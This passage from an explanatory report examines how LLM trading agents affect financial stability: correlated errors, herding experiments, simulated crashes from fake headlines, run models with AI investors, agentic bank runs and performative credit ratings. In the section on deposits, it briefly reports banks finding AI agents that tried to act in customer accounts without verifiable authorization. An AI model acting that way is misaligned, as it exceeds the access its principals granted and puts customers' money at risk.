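Ross and colleagues then let LLMs trade a single asset for 100 rounds, during which its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each market mixed copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) with traders who bought and sold at random. With all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as the LLMs' share of the traders rose. Agreement among traders speeds up the price correction when their information is good.

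The models differed mainly in how aggressively they traded. Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap and, in a market without random traders, left an average gap of 1.3. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously and left an average gap of 2.1. This fits the earlier model of corrections toward a target, in which a stronger correction closes the gap sooner, within limits.

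In another test, every trader also read eight pieces of commentary in each round. In one version the comments were generic and conflicting, and every order the LLMs placed moved the price toward true value. According to all eight comments in the other version, the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and traders should use a lower figure. The average pricing error then rose with the LLMs' share, and in a market of LLMs alone it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Of the orders from Gemini (here 2.0 Flash), 68 percent still moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet, which was worse than chance.

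Volatility rose with the LLMs' share even when the comments were harmless, although prices tracked true value more closely in that case. Some of the added volatility is unavoidable, because a price that follows true value has to jump when true value jumps.

The experiment is small, with five runs per setting in the first test and three in the second. It used one asset, fixed rules for liquidity and small or mid-sized models. Nobody tested how people would trade after reading the same eight comments, which were closer to instructions than to rumors. The second test is also better evidence about shared information than about shared models, since traders using different models would have read the same comments.

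Ross and colleagues separate these causes by splitting the variance into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all traders because they see the same things, and a part unique to each trader. If these make up 30, 40 and 30 percent, two copies of one model have a correlation of 0.7 and two models from different families have a correlation of 0.4. Begin and colleagues measured nearly the same values, 0.68 and 0.40, across four model families. A bank that switches to another supplier's model no longer shares the first 30 percent with users of its old model, but it still shares the 40 percent that comes from reading the same news.

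### Copying others and reasoning alike

Experiments at the US Federal Reserve seem to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals, using LLMs in place of the people. The LLMs trade an asset whose final value is 0, 50 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70 percent of the time, and can also see the price and all earlier trades. Hansen and Lee use "herding" in a narrow sense, to mean ignoring the private signal and following the majority.

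The study had two versions. In the first, everyone knows that news has moved the value to 0 or 100. In the second, the chance of any news is only 15 percent, and the traders who receive signals know that news has occurred, but the dealer who sets the price does not. The table uses results from the June 2026 update, Hansen and Lee (2026), which averages results across four LLMs.

| Decision | People, news certain | LLMs, news certain | People, news uncertain | LLMs, news uncertain |
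|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Same trade, and with the majority (herding) | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

The LLMs never followed the majority, and when they ignored their signals, they traded against it. But the professionals rarely herded either. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from professionals who stayed out of the market or ignored their signals in other ways.

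The LLMs also avoided herding when it would have been profitable. In the second version, the dealer underestimates how much earlier trades reveal, so the price moves too little and following the crowd can make money. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned from its signal alone that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought either way.

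After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A bank that trains its models for profit therefore has a reason to teach them to herd. In longer simulated markets, these profit-seeking traders usually brought the price to its true value faster than the others. In a few runs, though, a wrong early signal set off a wave of copying that left the price far from its true value. This pattern is much like that of fast trading firms, which also have good ordinary days and rare bad ones.

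These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because herding, in the broad sense of acting as others act, has two causes. Traders may copy one another, or they may reason alike from the same information. Hansen and Lee tested copying by giving the agents separate signals, and the LLMs used this independent evidence. Ross and colleagues gave all the traders the same misleading comments, so the traders could make the same mistake without copying one another.

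LLMs can copy one another less than human analysts do and still have more closely correlated errors. As an invented example, suppose that shared training and shared news give LLMs' errors a correlation of 0.4. A hundred LLMs that never copy one another are then worth about 2.5 independent analysts. Suppose also that people's errors have a correlation of only 0.1, because their schooling and experience differ, and that copying raises it to 0.3. A hundred people are then worth about 3.3 independent analysts.

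One of Hansen and Lee's tests shows how AI agents can make the same error without copying each other, because they reason alike. The experimenters replaced the original white and blue signals with red for good and green for bad, the reverse of the usual convention in Western markets. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so newer models may be less prone to this particular error.

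LLMs may still copy others. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options. They got no reward for agreeing, but some of the most capable models settled on the same option. Unlike the Federal Reserve's agents, these had no private evidence. In *Fin-Bias*, a study discussed in Ren, Zhang and colleagues' *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), models largely repeated whatever analyst rating a report contained, even a fake one.

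Findings on price bubbles are mixed too. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that LLMs usually kept prices near true value in a type of experiment where people tend to produce booms and crashes. According to *Machine Spirits* (2026), LLM traders can produce many kinds of market behavior, and it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

Shared models also make agreement harder to interpret. The theoretical paper *AI Information Cascades* considers people who see a series of others take the same action and don't know whether those others judged separately or followed the same AI forecast. A careful observer gives such agreement less weight and relies more on private evidence, which weakens the herding that shared advice would otherwise speed up. This only happens if the observer suspects a common source. A foreign ministry that hears the same warning from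 ten allies might count it as ten confirmations, when ten warnings with a correlation of 0.7 carry only as much information as about 1.4 independent ones.

### How many agents it takes to crash a market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for the point at which similar decisions cause a crash. They first asked three LLMs what to do with 300 shares in various market conditions. After an unsourced headline claimed that regulators were investigating the company, DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time and OpenAI's sold 77 percent of the time. The sales covered all or nearly all of the shares.

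The researchers then put agents that decide in this way into a simulated market for one asset with a true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price was below true value. Without LLM agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's pattern, it lowered the price by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs. It did so in 30 percent of runs with 150 agents, 92 percent with 200, and 100 percent with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were similar.

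The threshold depends on how fast other traders can buy. They buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of underpricing, so they can absorb 400 shares a second before the price is $5 too low. Four hundred agents, of whom 14 in 15 see the headline, sell about 470 shares a second over four minutes, more than the market can absorb. Two hundred agents sell only about 230 a second, which the market could absorb if the orders arrived smoothly. They still cause a crash because each agent sells everything in one order and each sale moves the price further as volatility rises. Without the volatility effect, or with each sale split into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash.

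A mixture of models steadies a market only against events to which the models respond differently. Mixing the three models did almost nothing to prevent crashes after the headline. Two hundred mixed agents still caused a crash in 92 percent of runs, because all three models sell on such news. Mixing did help in another test, in which a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent without any agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, which tend to sell when they are losing money in a falling market, the price fell by 17.3 percent. With 400 mixed agents it fell by 12.8 percent, because OpenAI's model ignores price changes.

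When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in 13 percent of runs instead of all of them, though 600 agents still caused one in 97 percent. When the 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall grew from 17.3 to 35.9 percent because they sold again before other traders had time to buy.

These agents trade without human approval, but one variation gives some indication of how human review might change the outcome. When the headline reached only half of the agents, a group of 200 no longer caused a crash, while a group of 400 still did every time. Reviewers who blocked half of the sales at random would have much the same effect, roughly doubling the number of agents needed for a crash, but a large enough group would still cause one.

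Familiar hoaxes were a poor test of the models' judgment. In 2013 hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to report falsely that an explosion at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Google's model sold in 28 percent of cases when given the original message, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. When "the President" replaced Obama's name, it sold in 96 percent. It seems to have recognized the event instead of judging the claim, and that would not help with a new hoax. OpenAI's model nearly always held its shares after the altered message and usually said that the news needed confirmation.

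The figure of 200 agents is for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1 percent of the more than 150,000 AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported by September 2026, although those 1,500 agents would all have to hold the same stock and decide in the same way. The simulation also uses only nine answers per model for each market condition, and it doesn't include a comparison with human shareholders, who might sell on such a headline too. When OpenAI's model made each decision live in the ten minutes after the headline, 200 agents caused a crash in nine of ten runs, the same result as with the prerecorded pattern.

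### What nobody has measured

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which LLMs act as portfolio managers. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare the LLMs with managers that follow fixed rules, looking at how they interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time. The project aims to find the conditions that amplify or dampen correlated decisions. Its poster also lists the goals of examining whether stress and uncertainty amplify the effects and exploring which interventions could change the agents' behavior. The project was still under way in June 2026.

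A correlation measured on quiet days may underestimate the correlation in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes in its theory that AI agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress, but notes that no experiment has tested this.

Project Logos will still be a simulation. The Bank of England plans to track firms' actual use of AI through surveys, a group of outside experts and information from its supervisors. These sources can show which models are popular, but not whether firms' trades go wrong at the same time. The surveys are also limited by what firms know, since about half of those in the Bank's 2024 survey reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use.

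Ren and colleagues found no study that records coordination between AI agents across firms in a live market, and none that applies the standard measures of herding to live AI trading. One of these measures compares the share of investors who buy a stock with the share expected if each chose independently. It would show whether firms using AI trade alike, but not why. Similar trades could come from copying, similar reasoning or correct responses to the same news. To distinguish these causes, a regulator would also need to know which model each firm used, what information it had received and when it gave its advice.

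## Runs: when it pays to act before everyone else

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 200 agents crashed a market because they responded alike to the same headline. Even without a misleading headline, investors who all know that a fund is sound may start a run on it if each expects the others to withdraw their money. A fund that has to sell its holdings quickly gets less for them, and the loss falls on whoever is still invested. Leaving therefore becomes more attractive as more investors leave, which economists call strategic complementarity. Banks are vulnerable in the same way, and so are rival armies that each fear being struck first.

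### A sound fund that can fail

Suppose 100 investors have each put $100 into a fund, which holds $10,000 of bonds. The bonds are certain to pay $10,800 in a year. Any investor can redeem today for $100, which then earns nothing elsewhere. To pay redemptions the fund has to sell bonds at once, and a hurried sale brings in only 80 cents on the dollar, so each redemption uses up $125 of bonds. If *n* investors redeem, each of those who stay receives, in dollars,

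$$\frac{1.08\,(10{,}000 - 125n)}{100 - n}.$$

After 80 redemptions the bonds are gone. If all 100 investors try to leave, they share $8,000 and get $80 each. The table shows one investor's choice.

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $108 | $100 |
| 10 | $105 | $100 |
| 20 | $101 | $100 |
| 30 | $96 | $100 |
| 50 | $81 | $100 |
| 99 | $0 | $80 |

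This game has two equilibria, outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. If everyone stays, each gets $108, and leaving would bring only $100. If everyone leaves, each gets $80, and an investor who stayed would get nothing. Staying is still slightly better if 22 others leave, but if 23 others leave, the rest have a reason to follow. The fund can therefore recover from many small scares and then collapse in a slightly larger one, even though its bonds are as sound as before.

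Investors' expectations about each other decide the outcome only when a fund is neither very strong nor very weak. If the fund could sell its bonds quickly at full price, investors who stayed would get $108 no matter how many others left, so nobody would have a reason to run. If the bonds were going to pay less than $10,000, investors would do better to leave even if everyone else stayed.

### What AI changes in a model of crises

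The redemption game doesn't show which of its two outcomes will occur. Economists can predict a single outcome by assuming that investors are slightly unsure how strong the system is, as Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin did for currency crises in 1998. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) adapts this approach to a market with both human and AI investors.

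In the model, the financial system has a resilience *θ*, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches *θ*. An investor who runs gets 0. An investor who stays pays *c* and receives *b* if there is no crisis, which nets *b* − *c* without a crisis and −*c* with one. If *c* = 2 and *b* = 5, an investor who stays gains 3 or loses 2.

Each investor has a private estimate of *θ*, which contains some error, and runs if the estimate is below a cutoff. Consider an investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. Everyone with a lower estimate runs, but she can't tell whether hers is among the lowest or the highest. To her, every share of runners between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the chance that the share stays below *θ* is *θ* itself. She is indifferent between running and staying when *bθ* − *c* = 0, which gives the threshold

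$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}.$$

With these numbers the threshold is 0.4, so a system will have a crisis unless it can survive losing 40 percent of its investors.

Danielsson and Uthemann then let AI improve the estimates. The size of the errors doesn't appear in *c*/*b*, so better estimates don't change how likely crises are, but they do change how many investors run. Suppose that estimates are spread evenly up to 0.1 on either side of the truth. Then 15 percent of investors run from a system with a resilience of 0.45, which survives, and 65 percent run from one with a resilience of 0.35, which fails. If the errors are at most 0.01, nobody runs from the stronger system and everybody runs from the weaker one. Better estimates therefore mean that sound institutions lose fewer investors, but failures come with less warning because investors no longer leave a few at a time beforehand.

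Suppose investors also see a public signal, such as a data vendor's risk score. If it is precise enough compared with their private estimates, they can predict one another well, and two equilibria become possible again. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to rely heavily on public information because they have similar designs and learn from overlapping data, which also makes their errors correlated. Even a small piece of coordinated misinformation could then make everyone switch from staying to running.

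This works against the benefit of better estimates only if AI sharpens public information more than private information. An AI system that learns more from a firm's confidential records makes it less likely that two equilibria exist. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

Speed enters the model as the chance of getting out. A human who tries to run succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends up like someone who stayed, while an AI agent always succeeds. If a fraction *µ* of investors are AI, the threshold becomes

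$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\,[(1-\mu)\,p + \mu].$$

The part in brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. With *c*/*b* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 without AI, 0.3 if half the investors are AI, and 0.4 if all are. Without AI, systems with a resilience between 0.2 and 0.4 were safe only because many investors couldn't leave in time.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will make crises faster and more severe, though they expect it to lower day-to-day volatility. They say a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

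The model supports some of these conclusions better than others. In the model, better estimates lead directly to more complete runs. The effect of speed depends on how slow people are now. If *p* is already 0.95, replacing every human with AI raises the threshold only from 0.38 to 0.40. The model can't show how long a crisis lasts, because every investor decides once and at the same time. It also leaves out the race to sell before prices fall, because running pays 0 whether an investor is first or last. Danielsson and Uthemann plausibly argue that this race happens in real markets, but they don't derive it from their equations.

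They also acknowledge that AI's better estimates may not extend to unprecedented crises, because AI learns from past data and every crisis differs in its details. Institutions that have come to trust AI in ordinary times could then rely on it most when its estimates are least accurate.

One of their proposals is for a central bank to commit in advance to provide money automatically once prices fall by a set amount, which would remove the bad equilibrium. In the fund example, a standing offer to buy the bonds at full price would guarantee $108 to investors who stayed, so nobody would have a reason to run and the central bank might never have to buy a bond.

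### Two kinds of AI investor

Danielsson and Uthemann treat AI investors as rational agents who maximize their payoffs. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how two kinds of AI decide whether to redeem shares in a simulated mutual fund. Their article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, appeared in the research bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB).

One kind of AI used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after every result. The other kind was an LLM, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it. The researchers varied the strength of the economy, which determined how likely the fund was to repay its investors.

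The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive if everyone left. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Redeeming brings a small but certain return, while staying occasionally brings nothing. After a loss, the program lowers its score for staying and stays less often, so it gets fewer results that could correct the score if the loss was bad luck.

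One loss can teach a program to redeem even when staying pays more on average. Suppose that redeeming always pays $100, and that staying pays $108 except for one time in 50, when it pays nothing, for an average of about $106. A program that scores staying at 108 and moves the score a tenth of the way toward each new result will lower it to 97.2 after a single loss. Because that is below 100, the program will now usually redeem. Three good results would bring the score back above 100, but the program gets them only if it sometimes tries staying anyway. Once many investors have learned to redeem, staying does pay less, which reinforces what they have learned.

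Other researchers have found that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices high, which benefits all of them. In the redemption game, such programs coordinate just as well, but on an outcome that hurts them all.

The LLM investors never redeemed from a strong fund. At middling strength, some redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. To find out why, Anand and colleagues used an LLM to identify what each investor expected the others to do, based on its written reasoning, and found that these expectations differed. For a fund of middling strength, economic theory allows both equilibria, and the instructions gave the LLMs no basis for choosing between them. As the fund's prospects improved, more of the LLMs expected the others to stay, and redemptions fell.

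The researchers then gave each investor a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the economy. The LLMs' expectations became more similar and they took the same action, even though their information differed. Shared commentary had also made LLMs more alike in the experiments of Ross and colleagues. Danielsson and Uthemann's model explains why private signals can have this effect. A private estimate gives each investor a rule, to leave if the estimate is low and stay if it is high, and a reason to think that others are using the same rule. The investors may still all leave, but whether they do should then depend on the fund's strength, which a supervisor can assess in advance.

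The signals had no effect on the Q-learning investors, which acted on past payoffs. A regulator who responds to a run by publishing better information could therefore slow withdrawals by one kind of AI but not the other.

These results come from simulations of a single game, so they don't show how often real trading systems make the hot-stove mistake. Firms that use trial-and-error learning can make their programs experiment more or train them on a wider range of histories. But the experiment shows that "AI investors" is too broad a category for predicting a run. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools.

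### Bubbles and the rewards for following a trend

Complementarity can also push prices up. An asset is more attractive today if others will pay more for it tomorrow, so a forecast of higher prices helps to raise them. *Machine Spirits* examined this by recreating a 2008 laboratory experiment with 15 LLMs in place of the human participants.

Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The price in each period is the average of their forecasts for the next period plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05 to account for interest. The asset's true value is 60. If all six raise their forecasts by 10, the price rises by about 9.5. When everyone expects the last known gap between price and true value to persist, the loop gain (the size of each new gap relative to the last) is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so the gap slowly closes. If they instead expect the gap to grow by a tenth, the gain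 is 1.1/1.05, or about 1.05, and the gap widens into a bubble.

The researchers counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In markets made up of copies of one model, five of the 15 LLMs formed bubbles, four of them in every run and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 40 percent of runs. Seven others formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts showed a consistent bias. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini and two of Google's Gemini models, kept the price at or very near 60. Human participants had produced bubbles in five of six markets, so most of these LLMs were steadier than people.

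Bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability. A model forms a bubble only if it can extrapolate an accelerating trend and tends to do so, but more capable models calculate that the asset is worth 60. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble every time with its reasoning switched on, but none with it switched off.

Mixing models made the outcome harder to predict. The researchers put six different LLMs in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles in single-model markets, but the mixed market had a bubble in about half the runs. In some runs, the first 25 periods were relatively calm. Diversity can reduce shared errors, but it may not help if steady traders start following unsteady ones.

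To see how that happens, the researchers put one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini estimated how the other agents were forecasting and adjusted its own forecast accordingly, earning an average of 536 points per period. GPT-5 Mini, which combined its estimate of true value with the trend before dropping that estimate, averaged 320.

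Gemini, the more successful forecaster of the two, made the market more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini calmed it. With six copies of Qwen3-14B, a bubble took an average of 6.6 periods to peak, and the price took another 8.6 to halve. With Gemini in the group, these times fell to 6.1 and 5.9. With GPT-5 Mini, both rose to 9.2. This compares only two models, and Gemini had an unusual advantage. It sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in the instructions, probably because it had seen the 2008 experiment in its training data.

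The experiment's scoring also favors trend-following. Agents earn points for forecasting the price accurately and get nothing if they are off by more than 7, so an agent that correctly says during a bubble that the asset is worth 60 earns zero. In a real market, a trader with the same view could sell the asset, and may even be able to bet on a fall, which would push the price down. But a trader who bets against a bubble can be ruined if it lasts longer than their money, so real traders also face pressure to follow the crowd.

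### Deposits that move by themselves

AI agents acting for ordinary households could set off a classic bank run. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve raised this possibility in November in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 adds in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) that he thought a run might take only minutes.

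The run Barr described was hypothetical, and he said generative AI was not yet in wide use for autonomous trading. But EconoTimes reports that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorization. Barr proposed safeguards such as checking that a customer has agreed to the specific action and putting technical limits on what an agent can do. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents to the Federal Reserve's own survey called AI a salient risk. The worries listed are cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, so the survey is weaker evidence of concern about runs than the 87 percent may suggest.

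Unlike joining a run, moving money for a better rate benefits a customer whether or not others do the same, so it involves no complementarity. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, from the investment firm Apollo, describes assistants such as Meta's Muse that could sweep household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1 percent on average, into accounts paying 3.3 to 5.0 percent. The amounts could still be large, since three big US banks hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026).

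These inattentive customers also protect a bank against runs. In the fund example, suppose 80 of the 100 investors never look at their accounts. The other 20 can all leave, and those who remain will still get $101. A run can't start, because it takes 23 departures to make leaving worthwhile. If agents start watching on behalf of the 80, the fund gains a second, bad equilibrium, even if no agent makes a mistake.

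Technical hurdles and depositors' inertia currently hinder bank runs by AI agents, according to Crosman (2026) in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*. The same inertia applies to setting up an agent. US banks are also limiting agents' access to accounts, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). In Danielsson and Uthemann's terms, these restrictions lower the chance that an attempt to leave succeeds, and so lower the threshold for a crisis. They also protect banks from competition, which gives banks a reason besides safety to keep them.

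### When leaving early does good

Inattentive depositors protect bad banks as well as sound ones. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) argues that lenders can no longer count on easy profits from customers' inertia. More attentive depositors could also penalize banks for taking risks. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, owes its depositors $92 million, and loses $1 million a month on bad loans. After five months it still has $3 million more than it owes, so a buyer could take it over, or it could sell its assets at full value and repay everyone. After 14 months it is $6 million short. If depositors' AI agents spot the losses in month five and the depositors force the bank to fail then, the failure is smaller and cheaper than if they find out in month 14.

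This argument holds only if agents can tell weak banks from sound ones. The LLM investors in the ECB experiment could do so in extreme cases, and in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, better estimates reduce needless departures without making crises more likely. Q-learning investors that flee every fund do not discipline managers, because careful managers lose as many customers as reckless ones.

When investors act matters as much as whether their analysis is accurate. The fund in the example loses 20 cents on the dollar only because it has to sell at once. If the same investors noticed a problem at different times and left over several months, the fund could sell its bonds gradually at better prices, and those who stayed would lose less. Faster analysis helps if the first investors leave earlier as a result, but it does harm if it leads everyone to leave at the same time.

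Banks and funds can also prepare by holding more cash. If the fund kept half its money in cash, it would take 62 departures instead of 23 to make leaving worthwhile, but its investors would earn $4 a year on their $100 instead of $8. A fund has a strong reason to accept that lower return before any trouble starts if its customers might all leave within minutes, but little reason if they never leave.

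## Credit ratings and other forecasts that change what they predict

In the fund example, investors ran because they expected others to run. A published forecast can create that expectation. If a widely read analyst predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. Forecasts about banks, companies and governments are often performative, unlike weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather.

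Credit ratings are a well-studied example. A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Their scales go down from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) in steps called notches. Grades of BBB− (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher count as investment grade, and lower ones as speculative.

### How a rating acts on the borrower

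A downgrade usually raises the borrower's interest costs, most sharply near the bottom of investment grade. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999), in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, cite Moody's figures from October 1994. Bonds with the top grade yielded about 8 percent, and bonds with the lowest investment grade about 9 percent. Bonds only two notches lower yielded 10 percent.

Regulation helps explain why that line matters. Since 1936, US rules have barred various financial institutions from holding speculative bonds, according to *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn, 2002), and pension funds often have similar guidelines. A downgrade can therefore force some investors to sell. It can also require banks to hold more capital, because the international Basel II rules tie capital requirements to ratings, as *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* explains.

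Many contracts contain rating triggers, clauses that let lenders demand higher interest, collateral or early repayment after a downgrade. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5 percent of companies reported exposure to such triggers.

Downgrades often follow bad news, so it is hard to tell whether investors are reacting to the rating or to the news. Manso cites a case that helps separate the two. In 2005, Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices classified bonds on which the rating agencies disagreed. Some bonds moved from speculative to investment grade in the indices, although nothing had changed at the companies that issued them. These bonds earned unusually high returns after the announcement, so the label itself has some effect.

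### AIG in September 2008

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had about $1 trillion in assets and had once held an AAA rating. It also sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds. Its most troublesome swaps covered $78 billion of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. As these securities lost value, the swaps' buyers could demand collateral, money that AIG handed over to guarantee that it would pay.

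How much collateral AIG's counterparties could demand depended partly on AIG's own rating. McDonald and Paulson (2015) report in *AIG in Hindsight* that AIG owed the French bank Société Générale collateral only for losses of more than 8 percent, but that this threshold fell if the agencies downgraded AIG or the securities. In August 2008 AIG warned that downgrades could let its counterparties demand more than $14 billion in additional collateral, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008).

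On Monday, September 15, all three agencies downgraded AIG, Moody's by two notches and S&P by three. McDonald and Paulson report the collateral figures for the troublesome swaps.

| Date in 2008 | Total demanded | Total paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
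| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

Demands grew by $8.6 billion between Friday and Monday, after growing by $7.7 billion over the previous ten weeks and more. Société Générale's demand alone rose from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Using a broader measure, the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) puts the collateral calls and termination payments resulting from the downgrades at $20 billion. Moody's warned that it would probably downgrade AIG again unless the company fixed its shortage of cash and capital, but the downgrade had just made the cash shortage worse. The next day, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

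AIG was already in trouble before the agencies downgraded it. By the panel's account, AIG's own estimate of the shortfall on its balance sheet had doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion between Friday and Saturday. McDonald and Paulson find that two large bets on real estate cost the company more than $50 billion, and that some of the mortgage securities suffered permanent losses. Banks that had borrowed securities from AIG were also returning them and taking back their cash, $5.2 billion of it on that Monday alone. But the downgrades gave AIG less time to raise cash. It had planned to sell about $40 billion of assets over six to twelve months, and its counterparties now wanted their money at once.

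### How a rating can be accurate and still do harm

Suppose that a borrower's risk of default would be 4 percent without any rating. Each percentage point of risk that an agency publishes then adds *c* points of real risk, through higher interest costs and rating triggers. If the agency publishes an estimate of *r* percent, the real risk in percent is

$$d = 4 + c\,r.$$

The rating is accurate when *d* equals *r*, which happens at *r* = 4/(1 − *c*). For *c* = 0.5 the accurate rating is 8 percent, and for *c* = 0.9 it is 40 percent. In the second case, the rating causes 36 of the 40 points. The agency's record would still look excellent, because about 40 percent of borrowers with that rating would default.

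Here *c* is the loop gain. If the agency starts at 4 percent and keeps updating its rating to match the latest real risk, it publishes 6, 7 and 7.5 percent when *c* is 0.5. The rating soon settles near 8 percent. When *c* is 0.9, the agency publishes 7.6, 10.8 and 13.8 percent, and has reached only 27 percent after ten revisions. If *c* is above 1, no rating below 100 percent is accurate, and each revision makes the next one worse.

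Strong feedback also hides mistakes. If *c* is 0.9 and the agency publishes 50 percent instead of 40, then 49 percent of such borrowers will default, so the agency's ten-point error will look like a one-point error.

Real contracts often respond to ratings only at certain thresholds, which can make more than one rating accurate. Suppose publishing an estimate above 10 percent sets off triggers that add 30 percentage points of risk, while lower estimates have no effect. A borrower with an underlying risk of 9 percent then has two accurate ratings, 9 and 39 percent. If its underlying risk rises to 11 percent, the only accurate rating is 41 percent. Analysts call it a credit cliff when a small deterioration causes such a large increase in risk.

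Manso finds the same pattern in a fuller model, in which a company pays more interest as its rating falls and its owners decide when to default. Lower ratings lead them to default sooner, which justifies the lower ratings. The model can have a "soft" solution with high ratings and few defaults, and a "tough" one with low ratings and many. In Manso's main example, bankruptcy costs about 10 percent of the company's asset value in the tough solution and almost nothing in the soft one. Both sets of ratings are accurate, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the soft one. Some patterns of cash flow allow only one solution, so the problem doesn't always arise.

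The agencies have struggled with this circularity. In 2001, after the energy company Enron collapsed, S&P explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." Three years later, S&P accepted that ratings could reflect triggers. Moody's began testing whether companies would survive if all their triggers went off. Manso objects that a company can fail this test and still deserve a high rating, because the test shows only that the tough solution would be fatal.

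Manso's own remedy is for borrowers to pay the agency a small fee for as long as they survive, which gives it a reason to prefer the soft solution. Agencies already charge the borrowers they rate, a practice that critics blame for flattering ratings. He agrees that the fee must be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation, and he cites evidence that agencies favored large issuers of mortgage securities. Goldstein and Huang (2020), in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, find that inflated ratings can make the economy less efficient even when they still inform lenders.

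### Late downgrades in East Asia and the case for slow ratings

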